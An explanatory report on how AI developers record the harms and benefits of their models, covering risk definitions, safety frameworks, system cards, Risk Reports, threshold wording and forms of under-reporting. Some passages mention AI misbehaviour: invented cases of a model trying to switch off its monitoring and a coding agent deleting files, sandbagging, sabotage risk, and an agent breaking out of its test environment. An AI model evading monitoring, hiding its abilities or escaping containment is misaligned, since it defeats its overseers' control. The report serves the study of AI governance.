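# How AI developers report the harms and benefits of their systems, and what they leave out

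## What are downside and upside risks, and where do AI developers record them?

AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train general-purpose artificial intelligence models and sell access to them. These models can write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, so they can do harm and good in many ways, and nobody knows all of those ways when a model is released. Developers record the harms and benefits they know of or expect in separate documents for the public, regulators and investors. The meaning of "risk" varies among these documents.

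Downside risk is the possibility that an AI system causes harm. It has two components, the likelihood of the harm and its severity. Upside risk is the possibility that the system turns out better than expected. Developers usually call it "benefits" or "opportunities" in their documents.

### Two meanings of "risk"

The term "upside risk" makes sense in risk management, where "risk" covers good outcomes as well as the bad ones it refers to in ordinary English. A standard source for this usage is *Risk management* (2018), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and known to practitioners as ISO 31000. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where an effect is a deviation from the expected that can be positive, negative or both. eCampusOntario's *ISO 31000:2018*, a textbook chapter, describes the same idea as "an upside or a downside".

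ISO wrote the standard for organisations that face risk, so the "objectives" in that definition are the organisation's own. Harm to a stranger counts as a risk if the organisation aims to avoid it or expects it to lead to a lawsuit or a lost customer, but the definition does not require a developer to count the harm for its own sake.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted this usage for AI. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which "can be positive, negative, or both". It also gives a narrower formula for negative impacts, which combines the magnitude of the harm with its likelihood. A reader who saw only that formula would think the framework covered only harms. NIST also counts harm to individuals, communities, society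 and the planet, so its definition depends less than ISO's on what the developer wants. The wording of both may change, because NIST is revising its framework and ISO is preparing a third edition of its standard.

The European Union's AI Act leaves the upside out of its definition of risk. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the Act's definitions, describes risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The narrower term "systemic risk" covers dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models, such as negative effects on public health, safety or fundamental rights that can spread at scale. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the Act "a product safety legislation at heart". That fits the omission, since product safety laws focus on the harm a product could do rather than on its benefits.

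Researchers who write about frontier AI, the most capable systems, have had to choose between the two meanings of risk. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) keep the general structure of ISO 31000 but take their content from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. They do so because protecting human life comes first in this field. ISO 31000 lets an organisation "treat" a risk by transferring it to someone else or by accepting it, but Ziosi and colleagues exclude both options because neither reduces harm. If a developer insures itself against lawsuits, for example, it has treated a risk in the ISO 31000 sense, but the people its model might injure are as exposed as before.

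But under the narrow definition, a developer records only harms, so the record doesn't show what the public would lose if the developer held the model back.

### What a developer writes down under each definition

Suppose a developer builds a chemistry assistant and expects it to find two promising drug candidates a year. The assistant might find ten, and it might also help someone make a nerve agent. A developer using the EU definition of risk would record only the nerve agent, with a probability and a severity. A developer strictly following ISO 31000 would record both the nerve agent and the ten candidates, because both differ from what it expected, and would give the source, event, consequences and likelihood for each. The two expected candidates are a benefit but, strictly, not a risk under either definition.

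NIST's list covers those two as well. NIST asks developers to document the system's potential benefits when used as intended, its potential costs, including non-monetary ones, and the likelihood and magnitude of every impact they identify, beneficial or harmful. The evidence can come from expected use, past uses of AI in similar settings, public incident reports or comments from outsiders. Developers should also document the risks they will not or cannot measure, and the harmful residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards. A complete NIST file on the chemistry assistant would therefore cover the hoped-for drugs, the nerve agent risk that remains after safeguards, and whatever the developer has not found out.

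The European paperwork covers harm in much more detail and has no entry for benefits. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the details. The chapter is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that gives developers of the most capable models one way to comply with the Act. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, either in words (an "unlikely" event with a "high" impact) or in numbers (a range of percentages and a range of euros). They also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. The Code's preamble does mention benefits, and encourages safeguards that block dangerous biology without needlessly making a model less useful in medicine.

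### The documents, in the order in which a model meets them

The developer itself writes all six kinds of document in the table.

| Document | When | Main readers | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Before release, as a standing policy | Staff, regulators, outside researchers | Anthropic publishes its own; under the EU Code, a summary where necessary |
| System card or model card | At release | Users, researchers, journalists | Yes |
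| Risk Report (Anthropic) | Periodically | Outside reviewers and the public | Yes, with redactions |
| Model Report (EU) | By the time the model goes on the EU market | European AI Office | A summary where necessary |
| Incident notice (EU) | Within days of learning of a serious incident | AI Office, national authorities | The Code contains no duty to publish it |
| Securities filing | When the company offers shares to the public | Investors, the securities regulator | Yes |

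A safety framework sets out which severe risks a developer tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. Under the EU Code a framework defines measurable tiers of risk, at least one of them above the level that the current model has reached, and estimates when a future model will pass the highest tier so far. A framework contains little about any particular model. It fixes in advance what the developer will count as dangerous, and a reader can hold the later documents against it, provided that the developer has not rewritten it in the meantime. (Signatories of the Code attach a changelog to each new version.)

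AI developers publish a card when they release a model. A model card is a short document on one model's uses, performance and limits. A system card is longer and covers capabilities, safety tests and safeguards.

The Risk Report is broader than either card. In it, Anthropic assesses the overall risk of its models and states whether the benefits justify that risk, so the report covers both meanings of "risk". Anthropic's policy provides for publication, redactions and outside review. GovAI welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's self-reporting.

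A Model Report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. It contains a description of the model and its expected uses, the developer's reasons for going ahead, test results, any available reports from outside evaluators, and an outline of how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months. The Office receives the full report unless national security law requires redactions. Signatories publish a summary for the public only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken a safeguard. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about five to fifteen companies would fall under these rules.

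An incident notice reports what a model did, while everything discussed so far concerns what a model might do. An incident, in the broad sense, is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits. The Act's narrower term, "serious incident", requires an actual result: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Signatories of the Code send a first notice within two to fifteen days, depending on the type of harm. The notice includes the dates, the victims, the chain of events and the model involved. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) breaks out of its test environment but harms nothing, the event may count only as a "near miss". A near miss does not require its own notice, though it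 can oblige the developer to update the Model Report.

The last type of record is the securities filing, which only a company that raises money from public investors has to write. Anthropic submitted one, an S-1 registration for its first sale of shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages concern risk, and that Anthropic warns in them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. The section's length says little about whose risks it describes. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that a failure to manage AI safety could damage its brand, business and financial results, which fits ISO's definition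 of risk as an effect on the organisation's own objectives. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company tells everybody else little about the risks to them. A prospectus exists to tell shareholders what they might lose. The filing also mentions the upside, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, jokes about how often Anthropic promises to maximize the upside and minimize the downside.

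### Four forms of under-reporting

Under-reporting means publishing less, later or milder information about harm than the developer has or could readily have obtained, whatever the motive. A developer that leaves the details of a working attack out of its system card is under-reporting in this sense, though most people would approve. Under-reporting also depends on the audience, since a result that appears only in a Model Report reaches the AI Office but not the public.

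The gap can arise in four ways, and the examples that follow are all invented. One is that a developer may never test for a risk. For example, a company might release a voice assistant in forty languages but check how it answers suicidal callers only in English. The system card would report the English result correctly, but nobody inside or outside the company would know how the assistant answers those callers in Tagalog.

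A developer may also run a test and not publish the result. For example, a company might run three trials in which students plan a hazardous laboratory procedure, half of them with its model and half without. The model makes no difference in two trials, but in the other, the students who have it do far better. The system card describes only the two trials that found no difference. If the company chose them for that reason, this is selective reporting, which means choosing which results to publish according to what they show.

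Developers publish some results late. Suppose a company's testers find in March that its coding agent deletes files it should have kept in one run out of 200. The company starts selling the agent in April but doesn't publish the figure until October, in the card for its next model. The figure is accurate and complete, but customers didn't have it when making decisions about the agent during those six months.

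A developer can also publish a result on time but play it down. Suppose testers give a model 100 long tasks and 1,900 short ones, and it tries to switch off its monitoring software in 12% of the long tasks and none of the short ones. The developer publishes only the rate across all 2,000 tasks, 0.6%, and calls the behaviour rare. That figure is correct, but a customer who wants the model for long tasks needs to know the 12% rate.

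The voice assistant differs from the other three cases because no result exists for the callers who speak Tagalog. The laboratory trials, the deleted files and the 12% figure are all in a company's records, where an auditor or a court could compare them with what the company published. NIST points out that an inability to measure a risk does not make the risk high or low, so an outsider cannot assume the worst about the voice assistant. Its Tagalog answers may even be better than its English ones.

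A missing test counts as under-reporting if the developer could readily have run it, a standard that has to come from outside the company's files. The voice assistant's developer fairly clearly could have, since it already had a method and lacked only translators. It is harder to fault a developer for not running a trial that would take a thousand volunteers and two years. A developer can at least list what it did not test, as NIST asks, so that readers know what is missing, even if they don't know what the results would have been.

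The remedies for withheld results and missing tests also differ. Signatories of the EU Code give the AI Office "all results of model evaluations" that bear on systemic risk, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. This can reveal results that the developer withheld from the public or softened, but it can't reveal what an unrun test would have found. To address missing tests, the Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, whether or not it suspects a problem: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Bad answers to suicidal callers are not on this list, so a company would examine them only if it found them in its own search for further risks, in which the Code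 tells it to consider public mental health.

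## How do developers document potential harms?

Signatories of the EU Code must assess several dangers, including biological weapons, which Anthropic also tests for under its own policy. Anthropic's process has seven parts: a scenario of harm, the capability that would make it possible, tests for that capability, a threshold, safeguards, an estimate of the residual risk and a decision about release. A reader needs three documents to follow all seven for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on September 22, 2026. The safety framework contains the scenario and the threshold, and the system card covers the tests, the safeguards and the release. Anthropic estimates the residual risk in a Risk Report, and the latest one predates the model.

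### One danger, from scenario to release

Anthropic describes two scenarios in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In one, people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, use a model to make and deploy a known chemical or biological weapon. In the other, a well-funded team uses a model to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

Each scenario has a matching capability. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help the people with basic training. For "CB-2", it must be able to replace the scarce experts a team would need to design a new agent, check that it works and spread it. Anthropic suggests there are hundreds of such experts. Its baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed year matters because a comparison with today's rival models would show less and less added help as those rivals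 improved.

Anthropic runs two kinds of test for these capabilities. In human-run tests, experts and non-experts try to get a model's help with a weapon, and the company judges how good the help is. In automated tests, the model does tasks a computer can score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks before Opus 5.5, includes two automated tests for CB-2. One tests RNA sequence design, and the other tests whether the model can predict which altered protein shells of AAV, a harmless virus common in gene therapy, will still package its genetic material. Both are safe stand-ins for the design skills a weapon-maker would need. Earlier cards used other methods too. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 lists trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, and a test of whether it could get dangerous DNA orders past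 suppliers' screening.

The space a test takes up in a card is a poor guide to its influence. Automated biological tests fill about eleven pages of the Mythos 5.1 card and human-run tests about two. But according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique, the decision on CB-2 depends mostly on the human-run tests, in which the model fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. It is much harder for an outsider to check an expert's opinion that a plan lacked judgement than to compare a score with other models' scores.

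The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports the biological result by comparison with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Its reason is that the model "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 directly, but this argument depends on the decision about Mythos 5.1, which the company held "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the June card for Mythos 5, had already called the CB-2 decision on that model "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Over several releases, each model could differ only modestly from the last and one could still reach CB-2.

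Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the "expanded biological safeguards" that it already used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. (Fable and Mythos are the same model in two forms: Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos goes to vetted users.) The policy sets a minimum for such safeguards, which Anthropic calls ASL-3 protections:

- classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous exchanges;
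- exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users;
- continual attempts to get around the classifiers, including rewards for outsiders who manage it;
- security controls against theft of the model.

These safeguards also block some legitimate science. Organisations whose biological research is affected can apply for verified access, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

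In the card's summary, Anthropic rates the residual risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as "low". It gives no such rating for biological weapons, where it describes the capability and then the safeguards and the release.

Anthropic's policy would not have required it to hold Opus 5.5 back if the model had reached CB-2. For a CB-2 model, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses, and work with policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. Opus 5.5 already has expanded safeguards, so the first promise might have changed little. The policy also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which even a well-resourced attacker would be unlikely to break the safeguards or steal the model, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following that standard alone. Readers can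 therefore learn more from the CB-2 decision about what the model can do than about what Anthropic would have done next.

### What a Risk Report must contain

A system card describes one release, while a Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models, plus any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each one describes the situation on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. The company says it aims to make these reports more thorough than its system cards.

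The policy partly fills the gaps in this schedule. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model without waiting for the next report. For an internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to do so. Greater biological risk alone doesn't trigger this deadline for an internal model, presumably because outsiders can't use it.

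The policy requires five kinds of factual content:

- how Anthropic chooses which catastrophic risks to assess;
- a description of each threat, covering at least the two weapons scenarios, misalignment and automated research;
- for each model, the results of tests of its capabilities and behaviour, and other evidence where appropriate;
- the safeguards in place on the coverage date and how effective they are;
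- any other considerations that are material to the analysis.

Anthropic must then analyse the threats one at a time. For each, it assesses the residual risk in absolute terms and discusses whether it has crossed the relevant threshold and, if applicable, whether its safeguards meet the industry-wide recommendation. It then gives an overall assessment, explains whether the benefits justify the risks, and describes its plans for further monitoring. Finally, it must review safeguards that changed or lapsed since the previous report, decisions to use models internally in the meantime, and safety goals it missed.

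Developers' documentation of potential harms varies a good deal in form. In the Risk Report that Anthropic published in February 2026, the chapter on new chemical and biological weapons takes about seven pages. It describes the threat, the models' use and capabilities, and the safeguards, then gives an overall assessment. The misalignment chapter in the August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is many times longer and sets out a formal argument in eight numbered claims. Anthropic claims, for example, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment which is both pervasive and undiscovered is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment it knows about. Numbering the claims lets a critic point to the one that fails. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the chapter from outside in *Review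 of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The August report's analysis of weapons and automated research is less formal, as the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out.

Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment as "low" in August, up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, reports that ratings got worse for two of four threats, misalignment and known chemical and biological weapons, but that neither rose above "low".

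The rating for known weapons changed because a safeguard had failed. Anthropic had found that its biological classifiers were not running on some of its traffic, the contractor chats that The Next Web reported on, between May 2025 and April 2026. Nobody at the company had noticed the gap when it published its February report. Residual risk is hard to estimate because the estimate is wrong if a safeguard isn't running where the company thinks it is.

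Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but had less evidence for it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident" about Model 2, an internal model it had no plans to release, than in earlier reports. The company's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A rating can therefore stay the same from one report to the next while the evidence for it weakens, and readers have to look at the reasoning to notice.

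### How three developers' frameworks compare

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, uses two levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the "Critical" level could open up new ones. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets "critical capability levels" for each danger in its Frontier Safety Framework.

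| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms with thresholds | Known and new chemical or biological weapons; misalignment; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment, on an exploratory basis |
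| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, after advice from an internal group | Internal governance bodies |
| Promise to the public | A Risk Report every three to six months | Test results and reasons for deployment with major releases | An aim to inform governments of serious unmitigated risks |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks differ most in their coverage of cyber risk. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber test in the card, and that it saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, and so no equivalent of OpenAI's "Critical" label. (A separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, sets out how Anthropic meets its legal duties in California and the EU.) OpenAI also lists "research categories"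 for dangers it doesn't yet understand or can't yet test well. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* gives as examples autonomous replication and sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests.

All three companies decide for themselves whether their models have reached a threshold. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only when an argument about marginal risk plays a major part in the decision to go ahead.

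Outside testers contribute evidence but don't make the decisions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two that examined the model before release, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models) and Frontier Design. In the card, Anthropic writes that external testing was "consistent with" its decision on automated research. METR (2026), which had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, states that its work "was not meant to verify" compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Both statements can be true, but a reader who sees only Anthropic's could think METR had checked compliance with the threshold.

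Developers can also change what they promise. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In earlier versions, it committed to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3 separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be correct, but the change leaves the public with a weaker promise. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

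### What the wording of a threshold decision means

Developers announce their threshold decisions in a few recurring phrases, and a reader can infer something different from each.

"Threshold not reached" means that the developer believes it has enough evidence to place the model below the threshold. In the card for Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic writes that the model "does not cross" the threshold for automated AI research and is "not close to" replacing the company's researchers. A model below a threshold can still be harmful. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was below the CB-2 threshold, but also wrote that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

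Whether that finding crosses a threshold depends on how the developer defines the threshold. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The current CB-2 threshold instead covers models that could stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic last revised it on May 26, 2026, two weeks before the Mythos 5 card, "to better track the threat model of concern". The Mythos 5 finding seems much closer to the 2025 definition than to the current one. The current definition may well be the better test of danger, since expertise is what such teams lack. But readers who compare "not reached" across cards have to check which definition each card used.

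"Cannot rule out" means that the developer failed to show that the model is below the threshold. It doesn't prove that the model has the capability. In the case of OpenAI's Astra, the phrase was an early warning. OpenAI used it about Astra, which was then unreleased, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on August 7, 2026. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. On September 1, *Path to Astra* named it OpenAI's first model at that level.

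A developer can also be unable to rule out a capability because its tests have become too easy. If a model gets nearly full marks, the test can't show whether its ability is slightly or far above the level the questions require. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but it didn't want to rely on those assessments alone, so it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

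"Treated as reached" means the developer applies the safeguards without settling whether the model has the capability. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons. It now routinely uses the phrase for CB-1, including for Opus 5.5 and, in its Transparency Hub, for Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI has taken a similar approach to whole groups of models. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk.

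When a developer says a capability threshold is "treated as reached," readers can infer that the safeguards are supposed to be in force, but not how capable the model is. This practice is cautious, but it gives the developer less reason to find out how far a model exceeds the threshold, because the answer won't change the safeguards. Small differences in phrasing may mean little. On September 1, Anthropic wrote that it judged Mythos 5.1 to have CB-1 capabilities. Three weeks later, it wrote that it was treating Opus 5.5 as having them, though the two models' results differed only modestly.

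The blog post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* observes that Anthropic placed Fable 5 below CB-2 but still added safeguards against that danger. The post proposes warning levels below the main threshold that partial evidence would be enough to trigger. If developers set these levels before testing, they would have less room to rationalise the results, and outsiders could see why they had added extra safeguards. But the levels would be hard to tell apart for CB-2, because the decision depends so heavily on experts' opinions of a model's judgement.

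Anthropic also labels results "inconclusive" when it doesn't think it can interpret them. It tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training could run a covert influence campaign, and the model scored within the range associated with the company's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for the model and the campaign's targets were simulated. These objections are fair, but they don't show that the model is below the threshold. So Anthropic could as easily have written that it cannot rule the capability out, and readers would probably have taken that as a warning.

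## How do developers document benefits and weigh them against harms?

Anthropic assesses a danger such as biological weapons by describing a scenario, running tests, comparing the results with a threshold and assigning a rating. Developers report benefits less systematically, through test scores, launch posts and claims about science or the economy, and rarely weigh them against the harms. The main exception is Anthropic's Risk Report, in which the company has to say whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

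### Where benefits appear

Capability scores are the most common record of a model's potential benefits, but they don't separate those benefits from potential harms. Anthropic writes that its system cards cover capabilities "that may have dangerous as well as beneficial uses". For example, Anthropic uses the AAV protein-shell test for Mythos 5.1 as evidence about weapons, but a gene therapy laboratory might see a good score as a reason to buy access. Axios similarly writes that automated research could speed up technical progress and that people could also misuse it.

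A high accuracy score doesn't show that anyone benefits from a tool. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes research on AI tools for managing forests and wildfires. At the same level of accuracy, these tools may help someone who has to understand a wide area, but they offer little to field workers who already know the terrain.

Developers use launch posts and securities filings to tell potential customers and investors about their models' benefits. These readers mostly want to know what they themselves will get, so developers have little reason to cover benefits for anyone else in these documents.

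Claims about science and the economy come closer to what most people mean by a benefit, but they are harder to check than a score because the developer has to show what would have happened without the model. If a laboratory finds a drug with a model's help but would have found it a year later anyway, the benefit is having the drug a year sooner.

### Anthropic's risk-benefit determination

Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to include a "risk-benefit determination", in which the company explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks it has identified, and if so why. The policy gives no further detail on the method, so Anthropic can choose which unit and evidence to use and whose benefits to count. For harms, by contrast, the policy lists the threats, test results and safeguards that the report must cover.

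The policy puts safety ahead of benefits in one situation, when Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic must then delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

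Anthropic owes a fuller account when it relies on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available systems already pose. A developer makes a marginal-risk argument when it says that its own model changes little because rivals' models make the danger unavoidable. The extra duty applies if Anthropic decides that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by this argument. It must then discuss:

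- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors, now and in future;
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, including for safety research and policy;
- what it did to make the public aware of the risks and to encourage regulation.

The last item is a sensible condition on this argument, because a company that says it can't reduce the danger alone has to show that it tried to get everyone to help reduce it.

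Marginal-risk arguments need conditions because many companies can make them at once. Suppose ten companies sell similar models, and an attacker who fails with one can turn to another. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would hardly change the chance of an attack. If all ten act on that argument, none withdraws its model and the whole danger remains. Anthropic partly addresses this in its policy by promising to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small.

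Whether Anthropic must do the fuller analysis of benefits depends on its own rating of the risk. It rated every threat "low" or below in both of its 2026 Risk Reports, so it has not yet had to do one. This exemption is reasonable if the ratings are right, because a small risk needs only a small benefit to justify it. But a company that rates a risk too low also avoids the fuller analysis.

### Whether other frameworks ask for the same

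OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds depend only on harm. A model that could help someone build a weapon reaches them no matter how useful it is in medicine. Anthropic says that both companies adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months of its first policy. That was well before Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in February 2026, so the similarity doesn't extend to how it weighs benefits against harms in those reports.

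OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for deployment with major releases, and these could include benefits. In April 2025, it said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. This resembles Anthropic's marginal-risk procedure, except that OpenAI's conditions don't include an account of benefits.

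The EU Code of Practice doesn't call for developers to document benefits, though they may mention benefits when explaining to the AI Office why they are going ahead with a model. NIST's voluntary framework does call for developers to document them.

### What Anthropic's Risk Reports count as benefits

Anthropic's February 2026 report is just over a hundred pages long, and about four of those pages cover benefits. The company counts only its "differential impacts", meaning the good it does beyond what the AI industry would do anyway, and groups them into three kinds. This is the right comparison for a company that also argues from marginal risk, since a customer who could get the same help from a rival gains little from Anthropic.

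| Kind of benefit | Examples Anthropic gives | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Extra effort on especially useful applications | Discounts for nonprofits; partnerships in the life sciences; software that helps scientists search the literature and analyse genomes | 70–75% off for nonprofits; more than 10,000 scientists used the tools in 28 days |
| Making safer practices cheap enough for others to copy | Methods for training and inspecting models; defences against misuse and theft; the Responsible Scaling Policy itself | None |
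| Informing the public and governments | Advice on export controls and two California bills; data on AI's economic effects; system cards | None |

Neither the discount nor the count of 10,000 scientists as users is a result, such as a new treatment for a disease. Anthropic comes closest to claiming a result in genomics, where it believes its tools let Claude make "significant contributions" to research, but it doesn't name a finding. Outsiders can check much of the rest of the list because Anthropic links to its published research and policy work, but how much that work changed what other developers did is much harder to check.

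Much of the list is work to make AI safer, so the benefits the company counts are partly harms it hopes to prevent. A method that stops other companies' models from misbehaving could be very valuable, but its value depends on how dangerous those models would otherwise have been, which is as uncertain as anything in the report about harms.

Anthropic concludes that its development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do these things. It reaches this verdict in one short paragraph, after noting that it rates all the risks as low. The verdict also covers the company as a whole, so a reader can't tell whether a particular model passes. (The current policy promises these assessments for every model a report covers, but lets Anthropic group similar ones.)

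When Anthropic weighs benefits against harms, it leaves out the possibility that advancing the frontier helps other companies move faster, since they can copy its models' outputs, pick up its ideas and see what sells. Anthropic calls this a caveat that is difficult to analyse. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the company lists three considerations on each side and stops there, when the default view should be that faster development makes AI more dangerous. The blogger thinks a better argument for Anthropic is that a company has to be at the frontier to do the necessary safety research and to have bargaining power. On balance, the blogger thinks Anthropic is helpful.

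Anthropic changed the list in its August report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the new list includes the delayed release of a powerful model called Mythos Preview, limits on the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, support for some safety laws, and work on its models' character and welfare. Thezvi sums up the argument as "You should see the other guy." Several of the items are cases of restraint, which count as benefits only if a less careful company would otherwise have been in Anthropic's place.

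The August report gives rough numbers for one harm, the danger of a new biological weapon. In thezvi's account, Anthropic estimates a 1–10% chance that a given well-resourced group tries to develop one, a 1–10% chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses or accidentally releases it. The overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the three ranges if there are ten such groups. Anthropic also notes that even a 1% annual chance of another COVID-19 could mean expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars.

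Thezvi thinks several of these probabilities are too low, and can say which ones because Anthropic wrote them down. The benefits in thezvi's summary have no numbers that a critic could dispute in the same way. Webull reports that Anthropic still considers the benefits of its models to outweigh the harms. Its ratings for two of the four threats had worsened since February, and without a unit for the benefits, nobody outside the company can tell how much worse the ratings could get before Anthropic changed its conclusion.

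### A worked example

In February, Anthropic explained "expected" damages as the probability of each harm times its size, added up over all the harms. It said that it sometimes makes rough estimates of this kind and sometimes reasons informally. The same calculation works for benefits. Take an invented release with a 99% chance of a gain of 10 and a 1% chance of a loss of 500, both in millions of dollars. Its expected value is

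0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 9.9 − 5 = +4.9.

| Type of report | What a reader learns | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits only | A 99% chance of gaining 10 | +9.9 |
| Harms only | A 1% chance of losing 500 | −5.0 |
| Combined | Both | +4.9 |

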